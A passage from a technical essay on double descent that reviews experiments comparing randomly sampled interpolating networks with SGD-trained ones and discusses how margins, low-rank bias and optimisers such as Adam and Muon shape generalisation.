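The main weakness is the use of infinitely wide networks as a stand-in for random ones, because, as Pakman and colleagues object, results for infinitely wide networks don't directly apply to practical ones. Gradient descent and random sampling should also agree to some extent in very wide networks. If only the output layer of an infinitely wide network is trained, the network is a linear model with a Gaussian prior, for which gradient descent from a random start is equivalent to posterior sampling. Mingard and colleagues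 trained every layer of a finite network, so this argument did not guarantee their result, but it makes the result less surprising at a width of 1,024 than at a width of ten.

The agreement also weakened when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. The trained networks then had a test error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the random draws. The functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.3% of the draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. They think noisy labels weaken the preference for low-error functions, so the details of training can affect the outcome more. Another possibility is that the Gaussian process did not have to fit all the wrong labels. The squared-error calculation allows for noise in the numerical targets, and the assumed noise level affects how closely a draw follows them. Double descent is strongest with noisy labels, so this disagreement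 is more relevant to it than the close match on clean labels.

### Sixteen images and the choice of starting weights

Chiang and colleagues, who proposed the volume hypothesis, used guess and check on finite networks instead of an approximation, which restricted them to very small training sets. Coin flips would label 16 two-class images correctly only once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 images once in about 4.3 billion. They reported that random networks and SGD-trained ones had similar test accuracy when compared at the same normalised training loss.

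Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the similarity to the starting weights. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with five layers of weights, to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7 given eight training images of each. They collected 2,000 networks with zero training error from each method and tested them on 2,008 new images.

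Like Chiang and colleagues, they first drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1. SGD then averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's starting weights to the number of inputs its units receive, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

The scale of the weights has little effect on guess and check because the networks use rectified linear units. Without bias terms, doubling all the weights in one layer doubles the network's output but leaves its sign unchanged, so every image gets the same label. The scale of the prior had a large effect in the linear regression model, because a fit had to match numbers and not just signs.

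The scale of the starting weights does affect SGD. Drawing weights between −1 and 1 instead of between −0.2 and 0.2 makes them five times as large in each of five layers, so the output is 5⁵, or 3,125, times as large. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the amount by which the correct class's output exceeds the other's. The gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is about 0.27 when m is 1 and about two billionths when m is 20. With large starting weights, m is large as soon as the network labels an image correctly, and the gradient almost vanishes. SGD therefore practically stops at one of the first sets of weights it reaches that fit the training data. With smaller starting weights, SGD keeps moving the decision boundary away from the training images long after the network classifies them all correctly.

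Peleg and Hein tested the effect of this later training more directly by starting SGD from 500 random networks that already fitted all 16 images. Mean test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, and nearly all the networks improved. They had no training errors left to correct, so the gain must come from which fits SGD leads to. Peleg and Hein infer that the fits SGD tends to reach fill only a small part of the space of all fits.

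This is strong evidence against the claim that typical fits are as good as trained ones, at least with 16 images. It is weaker evidence against architectural bias, because the random networks still achieved roughly 70% of the well-trained networks' improvement over chance accuracy, which is about 50% on this task.

### The dispute over normalising the loss

Chiang and colleagues compared networks at equal loss, so they had to decide how to measure it. Once a network's output has the right sign for every training image, multiplying its weights by a large enough number makes the cross-entropy loss as small as one likes without changing any prediction. The raw loss therefore can't be used to rank networks that all fit the data. It has to be normalised to remove the effect of scale, and the two groups did this differently.

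Chiang and colleagues divided the network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms, each of which is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. This works reasonably well within one architecture, but it treats wide networks differently from narrow ones. A layer that copies its inputs to its outputs has a norm of 2 if it has four units and 10 if it has 100, although neither layer stretches or shrinks anything. With three such layers, the divisor is 8 for the narrow network and 1,000 for the wide one. If the two networks give the same output for an image, the wide one's normalised output is 125 times smaller, so it appears to fit much less confidently.

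Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the image changes. Dividing the output by the true constant gives a lower bound on the example's *margin*, its distance from the decision boundary. If the output is 3 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the margin is at least 1.5. They estimated the constant by taking the steepest slope at any training or test image. The true constant could be larger, so their version no longer guarantees a minimum margin, but it should follow the margin more closely than dividing by a product of norms does.

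The choice of loss reverses the apparent effect of width. Wider random networks have higher test accuracy at a fixed value of Chiang and colleagues' loss, but lower test accuracy at a fixed value of Peleg and Hein's. The first result had led Chiang and colleagues to conclude that widening a network enlarges the volume of good fits. Neither result describes a typical random network, because a given loss value may be ordinary at one width and unusual at another. If the loss understates the confidence of wide networks, the wide networks that reach a given value are exceptional and will tend to predict unusually well.

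For their main results, Peleg and Hein therefore used the average test accuracy of all the networks that fit the training data, which doesn't depend on any normalisation. This is also the quantity that matters for the second descent, since someone who draws a random interpolator can't choose its loss.

### Width helps training and depth helps neither

Peleg and Hein varied LeNet's width from a version with 269 parameters to the standard one with 43,746, on training sets of up to 32 digits. They did the same with photographs from CIFAR-10, using up to 24 images, and with two other architectures. For each training-set size, they collected 100 networks that fit the images in each of four sets, then averaged over the sets.

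After SGD, wider networks did clearly better in every case and had larger margins. The random networks' accuracy hardly changed with width, except for LeNet on CIFAR-10, where it rose until the networks had about a third of the standard width and then levelled off. The probability that a random network fits the training images also stayed nearly constant as width increased. A run with 128 digits gave the same pattern.

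The improvement with width appeared under SGD and mostly disappeared under random sampling, which could support the common claim about double descent. This result does not support the stronger claim that size harms random fits, because increasing the number of parameters from 269 to 43,746 did not visibly harm them.

When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it still fitted them all and generalised much better than it had with fewer images, so the narrow networks were not too simple for the task. The weights it learned also fit any smaller set taken from those 400 images, but SGD doesn't find such weights from only a few examples. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimiser could, which would make some of today's large widths unnecessary.

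The experiments also varied depth, from one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer up to the usual two convolutional and three fully connected layers. Random networks got consistently worse as layers were added, and were less likely to fit the data. Under SGD, deeper networks did worse or about the same, depending on the architecture and the task. SGD compensated for the extra depth in distinguishing 0 from 7, but on harder pairs, such as 3 and 5, its accuracy fell along with that of the random networks.

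Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, since it appears without an optimiser, but they don't conclude that depth is harmful in general. Deep networks generalise very well after training on enough data. Peleg and Hein suspect that random ones do too, but guess and check is far too slow to test this. Depth helps the random interpolator in Alexander and colleagues' matrix-factorisation model, which is another reason not to draw general conclusions from a few dozen images.

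### Measuring volume without waiting for a fit

Two groups have studied larger training sets with the *Wang-Landau algorithm*, which physicists introduced in 2001 to count how many states of a system have each energy. Suppose 1,000 times as many settings of a network's weights give 60% test accuracy as give 90%. A random walk that changes a few weights at a time would spend about 1,000 times as long at 60%. If we make the walk 1,000 times less likely to enter the 60% settings, it will spend equal time at both levels. The algorithm adjusts this factor until the times are equal, and the factor then gives the ratio of the two volumes.

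Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so that volume is simply a number of settings. For each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, the algorithm keeps an estimate g(A, Q) of how many settings have it. All the estimates start at 1, and the algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It flips a few randomly chosen weights and computes the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
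2. It accepts the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if that ratio is above 1.
3. It multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, which makes a return to that combination less likely.
4. When it has visited all combinations about equally often, it replaces f with its square root and resets the visit counts.

The factor f begins at e, about 2.718, and the run ends after f has shrunk to within about 0.001% of 1. The estimates are then correct up to a common multiplier. This is enough to find the most common test accuracy among the settings with no training errors, and a random interpolator's test accuracy will almost certainly be close to it. The test images are used only to measure the volumes, and a random interpolator is still drawn without using them.

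To make the calculation feasible, Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and with test accuracy inside a ten-percentage-point range, which they chose using trial runs. They also used four or six random walks at once, each covering part of the range and occasionally exchanging settings with its neighbours. The runs took between 11 and 27 days for training sets of 300 and 600 images.

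### Random networks that outperform SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) earlier applied the same idea to networks with continuous weights in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as energy. They defined the *entropy* of a given training loss and test accuracy as the logarithm of the volume of parameter space where networks have both. For all but the smallest networks, they used a version of the algorithm that moves every weight at once, as in a simulation of molecules.

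At each level of training loss, they compared the highest-entropy test result with SGD's average result. They tuned SGD's step size and batch size for each network.

| Task | Training examples | Parameters | Highest-entropy networks compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on two spirals | 40 | 116 in the smallest network | Clearly better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Clearly better |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | 76% accuracy against 68% |
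| Photographs of deer and frogs | 2,500 | 43,604 | Clearly better |
| Electrical properties of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

The figures for digits apply at a training loss of about 0.04. As a check, Yang and colleagues ran an ordinary molecular simulation of the same network at a low temperature. Its test accuracy rose slowly towards 76%, even between moments with nearly the same training loss, so an error in the volume estimates is unlikely to explain the result.

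The high-entropy networks' advantage shrank as networks got wider. In a regression task on spiral data, it was clear at a width of 30 and had disappeared at 1,000. The trained networks in that task used Adam, because SGD performed much worse. For house prices, the advantage had almost disappeared at a width of 100, and on the polymer data the two methods performed equally well at widths of 50 and 100. This is what we would expect if trained networks improve with width while random ones stay the same, as Peleg and Hein found.

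Random interpolators may not show the same advantage, because Yang and colleagues compared networks at equal training loss, while guess and check accepts any network with no training errors. They also kept every weight within ±2/√W, where W is the width. If the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for classifying digits, a training loss of 0.04 means the network typically gives the correct label a probability of about 96%. A network with bounded weights can't reach that confidence just by scaling up its output, so it probably has to keep the training images well away from its decision boundary. Guess and check also accepts networks that barely get the labels right, and those probably generalise worse.

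The SGD baseline may also be weak in the narrowest networks. Belkin and colleagues had found that SGD often gets stuck when training small networks, and 362 parameters is very few for 250 images in ten classes. Yang and colleagues call this network overparameterised because it has more parameters than images. But Belkin and colleagues' results fitted a threshold of one parameter for each image and class, which would be 2,500 here. So the advantage in narrow networks may arise partly because they are hard to train, even with good SGD settings.

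### Whether more data closes the gap

Pakman and colleagues proposed that these results differ because the studies used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used a few dozen images at most in their main experiments and found a large advantage for SGD, while Yang and colleagues mostly used hundreds or thousands of examples and found none. To study the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes, from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their base network has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 binary weights. A deeper version adds a second convolutional layer, and a wider version has 128 hidden units instead of 64.

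For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that adapts gradient descent to binary weights. They used Adam throughout, with either the full training set or a small batch at each step. The table shows the trained networks' lead over the most common random interpolator, in percentage points.

| Images and network | Lead of full-batch training at 30, 300 and 600 images | Lead of small-batch training at 30, 300 and 600 images |
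|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

Every gap narrowed between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, eight of the twelve narrowed further and four widened. Most of the increases were about a point or less, and even the largest, from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper MNIST network, was within the variation between training runs. At 600 images, trained networks were still ahead in every case, by 5.4 to 13.5 points. The random interpolators' test accuracies also varied less from draw to draw as the training set grew.

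The gap in percentage points shrinks partly because both methods improve with more data. For the base network on MNIST, as the training set grows from 30 to 300 and then 600 images, the random interpolator's error falls from 71.5% to 33.4% and then 25.0%, while the error after full-batch training falls from 41.3% to 16.8% and then 11.5%. The ratio of random to trained error therefore rises from 1.7 to 2.0 and then 2.2. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.6 and then 1.4. By this measure, more data brings random networks closer to trained ones on Fashion-MNIST but not on MNIST. In the noiseless linear model with 1,000 features, the difference also shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the ratio stays at two.

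The amount of data also cannot explain the whole conflict. Yang and colleagues found random networks about eight points ahead of SGD with 250 MNIST images, while Pakman and colleagues found them between 6.5 and 16.6 points behind with 300. Yang and colleagues also found a large advantage for random networks with only 40 training examples from two spirals. Peleg and Hein found the opposite with 32 digits. The small networks and the requirement of low loss with bounded weights seem at least as important as the amount of data.

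Other evidence supports a role for the amount of data. Mingard and colleagues found that training and sampling agreed more closely as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Training for 64 epochs after the first fit also made little difference to their comparison. With Adagrad, a variant of SGD, the average error after this extra training was 1.53%, close to the sampler's 1.61%. With 16 images, however, training beyond the first fit accounted for most of SGD's advantage over sampling.

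### Width again, and the limits of binary weights

Pakman and colleagues found that width helps random networks, contrary to Peleg and Hein. On MNIST, doubling the hidden layer raised the random interpolator's accuracy by 2.4 points at 30 images and by 2.1 points at both 300 and 600. Full-batch training gained less than a point each time. On Fashion-MNIST, the random interpolator gained 1.7 points at 30 images, lost 0.1 at 300 and gained 0.8 at 600. Full-batch training gained between 1.0 and 3.2 points.

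This is some evidence that random networks can improve with size beyond the interpolation threshold, contrary to the simplest form of the common claim. But it comes from doubling one layer once, and the improvements are small. Pakman and colleagues think the disagreement with Peleg and Hein comes from the particular networks and datasets. Extra depth had mixed effects on their random networks, but it lowered average accuracy after training in every comparison.

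Binary weights make the counting possible but limit the conclusions. Every setting of the weights has the same norm, so the experiment can't test the effect of weight scale, which strongly affected SGD in LeNet. Gradient descent also has to work indirectly, because a weight that can only be +1 or −1 can't change by a small step. A training method suited to continuous weights might outperform random sampling by more than BinaryConnect did. Pakman and colleagues present the experiment as a way to isolate the geometry of the problem and do not claim that it models large-scale training.

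Pakman and colleagues also distinguish their question from the one studied in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025). Those papers consider the volume of regions with low training error, whereas the volume hypothesis concerns how test error varies within those regions. A trained network could lie in a large region of networks that generalise well while even larger regions contain networks that generalise badly, so measuring the first volume alone would not settle whether the hypothesis is true. The two questions are still related, and Pakman and colleagues regard the tighter clustering they found with larger training sets as consistent with Fan and colleagues' results on how the volume of low-loss regions depends on the amount of data.

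### The part of the curve that these experiments miss

None of these studies tests random networks on both sides of the interpolation threshold. Even Peleg and Hein's narrowest network could fit any of their training sets, so their range of widths starts beyond the point where a peak would occur. Pakman and colleagues had more than 100 binary weights for every training image, and Mingard and colleagues approximated an infinitely wide network. Yang and colleagues varied the width, but compared networks at equal training loss and did not look for the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible. The experiments therefore provide evidence about the slope of the curve well past the threshold, but not about whether random networks have a peak.

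Guess and check is badly suited to finding a double descent peak. Below the interpolation threshold, no parameter setting fits the training data exactly, so the procedure never stops. Just above it, exact fits are likely to be extremely rare. An experiment would first need a rule for sampling at random when an exact fit is impossible. A natural rule is to draw from the settings with the fewest training errors.

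Noisy labels are also rare in these experiments. Only Mingard and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels, and they did so at a single width. Madhow and Wang prove that random interpolators can still generalise when some labels are wrong, but their upper limit on error, which grows with both the number of wrong labels and the width of the network, doesn't show whether the actual error rises or falls with width. A Wang-Landau calculation could test this on small networks by starting at a width where even the best setting of the weights leaves some training errors, then adding units while keeping the wrong labels the same.

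## What gradient descent adds in networks: wide margins and low rank

In Peleg and Hein's experiment, SGD kept improving networks that already labelled every training image correctly. For linear classifiers, theorists know exactly where this continued training leads. They also understand fairly well why gradient descent tends to find low-rank matrices in networks with several linear layers.

### Why training continues after the last error

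A linear classifier without an intercept predicts the positive class when w·x is above zero. Let m be w·x for a positive training example and −w·x for a negative one, so m is positive when the classifier is right. The *logistic loss*, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The data are *separable* if some w classifies every training example correctly. Doubling that w doubles every m and lowers the loss, so no finite w minimises it. Gradient descent keeps lengthening w, but only the direction of w affects the predicted classes.

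Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the *maximum-margin* separator, the one whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training example. The argument rests on the shape of the loss. For large m the loss is almost exactly e⁻ᵐ, so each example's pull on w is proportional to e⁻ᵐ. An example with m = 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with m = 20. As w grows, these ratios grow too, until only the examples nearest the boundary have any influence. From then on w is built up from those examples alone, with positive weights, and this is the condition that defines the maximum-margin separator. After t steps,

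w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example an m of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset.

Suppose the two training examples are (1, 0) in the positive class and (0, −2) in the negative class. Any w with two positive coefficients separates them. If gradient descent starts from zero and takes very small steps on the simpler loss e⁻ᵐ, the coefficients at time t are log(1 + t) and ½ log(1 + 4t). As t grows, the ratio of the second coefficient to the first approaches ½, which is the ratio in the maximum-margin direction.

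| Training time t | Training loss | Second coefficient divided by first | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000012 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The ratio would fall to 0.51 only when t is about 10³⁰. In general, the loss falls as 1/t, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t. In this example, though, most of the gain in margin comes early. The margin at t = 10 is already well above 0.49, the average for a direction picked uniformly from all those that separate the two points.

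In the limit, the starting point doesn't affect the direction of w, because w grows without bound while the starting values stay fixed. This differs from linear regression, where gradient descent from a random Gaussian start gave exactly the same distribution of results as guess and check. In practice, a large start can still matter for a long time. If w starts at (20, 0), the first coefficient barely moves until t is around 500 million. The LeNet networks that started with large weights had the same problem.

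*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* explains that standard bounds guarantee good generalisation for predictors with a wide margin. Wide margins are also linked to the second descent because, as with the minimum-norm fit, adding a feature cannot lengthen ŵ. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because extra features also make the inputs longer, and a margin's width is meaningful only relative to their length.

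Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epoch 400 and the end, training error fell from 0.07% to 0%, and validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%. Validation loss rose from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at the end. The theory predicts this rise, because growing weights make the classifier more confident about the examples it still gets wrong. Since test loss and test error can move in opposite directions, it helps to check which one a double descent plot shows.

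The theorem doesn't cover ordinary training of a deep network. Soudry and colleagues extended it to a network in which only one layer is trained and the rectified linear units eventually stop switching on and off. When all the layers are trained, many functions can tie for the widest margin, and the researchers expected gradient descent to be further biased towards some of them.

### Low rank from a small start

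A matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row. For example, if a rank-one 2 × 2 matrix has 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 at the bottom left, the missing entry must be 6. In general, the rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and a low-rank matrix can be described with far fewer numbers than it has entries. Recommendation systems rely on this to predict missing film ratings.

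Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied what happens when gradient descent learns such a matrix as a product of N square matrices. The factors are large enough to produce a matrix of any rank, so the hypothesis class is the same for every N. With very small steps and suitably matched factors, each singular value σ of the product grows at the rate

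N × σ^(2 − 2/N) × (the pull of the loss in that direction)

With a single matrix, the rate at which a singular value σ grows doesn't depend on σ. With two matrices the rate is proportional to σ, and with three to σ^(4/3). In a product, then, larger singular values grow faster. If all of them start close to zero, those that the gradient pushes hardest can fit the data before the others have grown much.

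A 2 × 2 matrix with one training example shows the size of the effect. The example requires twice the top-left entry plus the bottom-right entry to equal 4. If every factor starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, the other two entries stay at zero. The gradient of the loss is twice as large for the top-left entry as for the bottom-right. The next table gives the bottom-right entry after an exact fit, calculated from the growth law.

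| Starting size of each diagonal entry | One matrix | Two matrices | Three matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.0007 |

With two or three factors and a small start, the result is close to a rank-one matrix with 2 in the top-left corner. When training starts from 1, the number of factors makes almost no difference. The bias toward low rank therefore requires both the product structure and a small start.

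The preference doesn't guarantee the right answer. A matrix with 4 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere also has rank one and fits the same example, but gradient descent would end near the other matrix.

This bias seems to favour low rank more than a small norm, unlike the bias in linear regression. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent from tiny starting values finds the fit with the smallest *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values. That fit often has the lowest rank too, but not always. For the matrix with entries 1, 2 and 3, the smallest nuclear norm puts 1 in the missing place instead of the 6 that gives rank one. Arora and colleagues compared minimising the nuclear norm with training factorised matrices, using 100 × 100 matrices of rank five and ten. With plenty of known entries, both methods recovered the true matrix. With fewer entries, the trained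 factorisations had a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the fits with the smallest nuclear norm, and factorisations with three or four factors recovered the matrix much better than those with two.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, constructed counterexamples to the conjecture. They argue that, under some reasonable assumptions, gradient descent on a product of two matrices, starting from infinitely small values, is equivalent to a greedy procedure for finding a low-rank matrix. They think this effect is more likely to appear at the starting scales people use in practice when there are three or more matrices, because the starting values then don't need to be nearly as small.

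### Why width defeats guess and check

We can use the same model to study what a random interpolator does. Alexander and colleagues consider an unknown low-rank matrix W* and a set of measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The learner represents its estimate W as a product of d matrices with inner width k, possibly with a nonlinear function between them. They measure test error only on weighted sums perpendicular to all the training ones, whose values are not determined by an exact fit alone.

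Their first theorem shows that as the width k grows, the probability that guess and check reaches any given test error approaches the probability for a single draw from the prior, made without using the data. With a Gaussian prior, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The theorem covers linear layers and nonlinear functions that are symmetric about zero, such as tanh.

The 2 × 2 matrix with one missing entry shows why. With two factors and an inner width of one, the product is a column times a row, so it always has rank one. Any draw that matches the three known entries must have a 6 in the fourth place. With width k, the product is a sum of k such rank-one matrices, scaled to keep its typical size constant. By the central limit theorem, the four entries approach independent Gaussian variables as k grows. In this limit, the three known entries carry no information about the fourth,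 so guess and check fills it with a random number centred on zero, and the wide factorisation behaves like the linear model with a Gaussian prior.

For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues. Under that theorem, with two linear factors, suitable measurements and a small enough initialisation, gradient descent closely recovers W* with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues believe the two results together give the first proven case in which guess and check does worse than gradient descent.

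In this model, the width never restricts the rank. Since the layers are also linear, widening them adds parameters but no new functions, and there is no interpolation threshold to cross. The theorem therefore isolates the effect of the learning rule on a fixed hypothesis class. It does not cover the double descent peak, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that extra parameters always improve a randomly sampled fit.

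### Why depth rescues it

The second theorem reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose W* has rank one and length one, the layers are linear, the prior is Gaussian, and every draw is rescaled so that the product of its layers has length one. Then guess and check generalises almost perfectly as the depth d grows, with a chance of failure that shrinks as 1/d.

As in the deep linear networks, multiplying random matrices favours low rank, because the imbalance between directions grows with each factor. A deep product is therefore very likely to be close to rank one before it is fitted to any data. A 5 × 5 matrix has 25 entries, but a rank-one matrix of that size has only nine free numbers. A modest set of good measurements can determine these, so nearly every draw that fits the measurements is close to the true matrix. The architecture thus provides the low-rank preference that gradient descent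 provides in a shallow network.

Alexander and colleagues tested both results on 5 × 5 rank-one matrices with 15 measurements, running eight trials per setting. In each trial they made 100 million random draws for the width experiments and a billion for the depth experiments, then averaged the test errors of the draws they accepted. With two factors, guess and check got worse as width increased, until it did no better than chance. When they added factors instead, up to ten, its error approached that of gradient descent. The pattern held for linear layers, tanh and leaky rectified linear units, although the theorems don't cover leaky units and gradient descent did worse with them. Ordinary rectified linear units set so many entries to zero that guess and check almost never found a fit.

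When the experiments were repeated with rank-two matrices and 22 measurements, gradient descent did worse at larger depths because it settled on matrices whose effective rank was lower than the true rank. A strong preference for low rank can evidently make results worse when data are scarce.

### How fair the comparison is

The theorem on width keeps the training-loss threshold fixed while k goes to infinity. As Alexander and colleagues acknowledge, guess and check might still generalise well at any given width if the threshold were strict enough. They have another result without the fixed-threshold restriction, but it requires much stronger assumptions.

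The width experiments also used a rather loose threshold, accepting any draw with a training loss below 0.02. The average squared measurement in this set-up is 1/25, so a matrix of zeros would have a training loss of about 0.04. An accepted draw could therefore leave up to half of the variation in the training labels unexplained. The main depth experiments used a much stricter threshold of 0.0035.

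The priors also differed. In the depth experiments, every draw was rescaled to exactly the same length as the true matrix. In the width experiments with a Gaussian prior, the expected squared length of a draw was five times that of the true matrix. By a rough calculation, a draw that ignores the data has about six times the error of predicting zero everywhere, so "chance" is a low standard here. The linear model showed that scale affects random fits, so this mismatch probably made wide random networks look worse than necessary. The theorem doesn't depend on the mismatch, because it holds for a Gaussian prior of any fixed scale. The rescaling doesn't account for all of the benefit of depth either, because the trend also appeared in a version without rescaling.

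The width experiments show that gradient descent beats guess and check in wide factorisations when it starts from weights a thousandth of the usual size. They did not test it from weights of ordinary size, where its preference for low rank should be much weaker. I expect its advantage to shrink as the starting weights get larger, as it did in the calculation with one training example.

### Sampling noise is replaceable

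The sampling noise in SGD could also explain gradient descent's advantage, though the proofs about margins and low rank don't use it. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether a practical network needs this noise by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computing every gradient from all 50,000 images.

| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
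|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the size of each gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty in the last row discourages large gradients on small fixed blocks of images. It comes from an approximation of what SGD does on average, so it restores one effect of small batches without the randomness. These runs still used random shifts and reflections of the images. When Geiping and colleagues replaced these random changes with ten fixed variants of each image, full-batch training reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

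Most of the original 20-point gap closed before the penalty was added, which suggests that full-batch training had mainly been optimising poorly. Closing the last two points required both the penalty and the larger steps. Good accuracy on this task therefore doesn't require noise, but something else has to provide some of its effects. All the runs used gradients, so the experiment doesn't show how a random interpolator would perform.

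### Adam and Muon prefer other fits

If noise is replaceable, how an optimiser measures the size of a step may matter more. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes optimisers in these terms. Plain gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given Euclidean length. An idealised Adam limits the largest change to any single weight, so it moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient. Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, limits the largest singular value of the step, so it keeps the gradient's singular directions but gives them equal strength.

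Different optimisers favour different margins. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends earlier results on linear classifiers to a broad class of smooth networks. With step sizes that shrink over time, Adam favours a wide margin relative to the largest single weight, and Muon favours a wide margin relative to the singular values of the weight matrices. In the example with the points (1, 0) and (0, −2), the idealised Adam keeps moving in the direction (1, 1), so its Euclidean margin stays at 0.71, while gradient descent's approaches 0.89.

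The low-rank preference also changes with the optimiser. In the case with one training example, the idealised Adam and a full-batch Muon without momentum both increase the two diagonal entries equally. Both entries finish at 1.33, however small the initial weights, whereas gradient descent finishes with one entry near 2 and the other near 0.

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) ran nine optimisers on a larger problem, recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank three, and trained each until it fitted the measurements almost exactly. At their best step sizes, gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared step scale all recovered the matrix better than ordinary Adam and four other methods that adjust each weight separately. Adam's relative error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across a hundredfold range of step sizes. Gradually replacing its separate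 step scales for each weight with a shared one reduced the error from 0.570 to 0.201.

Singh's explanation is based on a symmetry. Rotating both factors together leaves their product unchanged, so the loss is the same for all rotated versions. Gradient descent also treats these versions alike, but Adam doesn't, because it scales each parameter's step separately and those scales depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. The symmetry is only part of the explanation. One optimiser that lacks it recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its step size shrank slowly enough, and another that respects it did worse than Adam because it grew all the singular values too evenly.

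Muon is the least settled case. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, find that it trains faster than gradient descent but loses the tendency to build up a solution from simple parts. In their experiments, it had difficulty finding structure shared by several tasks. Singh got a better result for Muon by choosing the step size that gave the best recovery, but at its fastest workable step size Muon recovered the matrix poorly. According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), full-batch Muon learns the singular directions together, whereas small-batch noise makes it learn the dominant ones first. Muon's simplicity bias may therefore come from small-batch noise, while gradient descent has this bias even with full batches.

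### A second descent under several optimisers

These differences seem to matter less for double descent, because the second descent persisted across several optimisers, at least on a small arithmetic task. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, with random wrong answers among the training labels, and varied the width from 17 to 4,097 units. Test error peaked near the interpolation threshold and fell again with Adam, Muon and AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay differently. They used full-batch training, so sampling noise cannot explain the second descent either. Plain SGD was inefficient on this task and needed careful tuning to generalise at all.

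The wider networks had learned both the addition rule and the wrong training labels. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights and discarded the rest, which mostly stored the wrong labels. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network added new pairs of numbers almost perfectly.

A second descent can therefore occur under optimisers with quite different biases, so it is unlikely to require the Euclidean margin or gradient descent's particular route to low rank. However, the default runs included weight decay, which favours small weights under any of these optimisers, and stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger networks. Separating the effect of weight decay from the optimisers' own biases would require the same curves without weight decay, along with random interpolators at each width.

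## How the comparison is used in arguments about AI alignment

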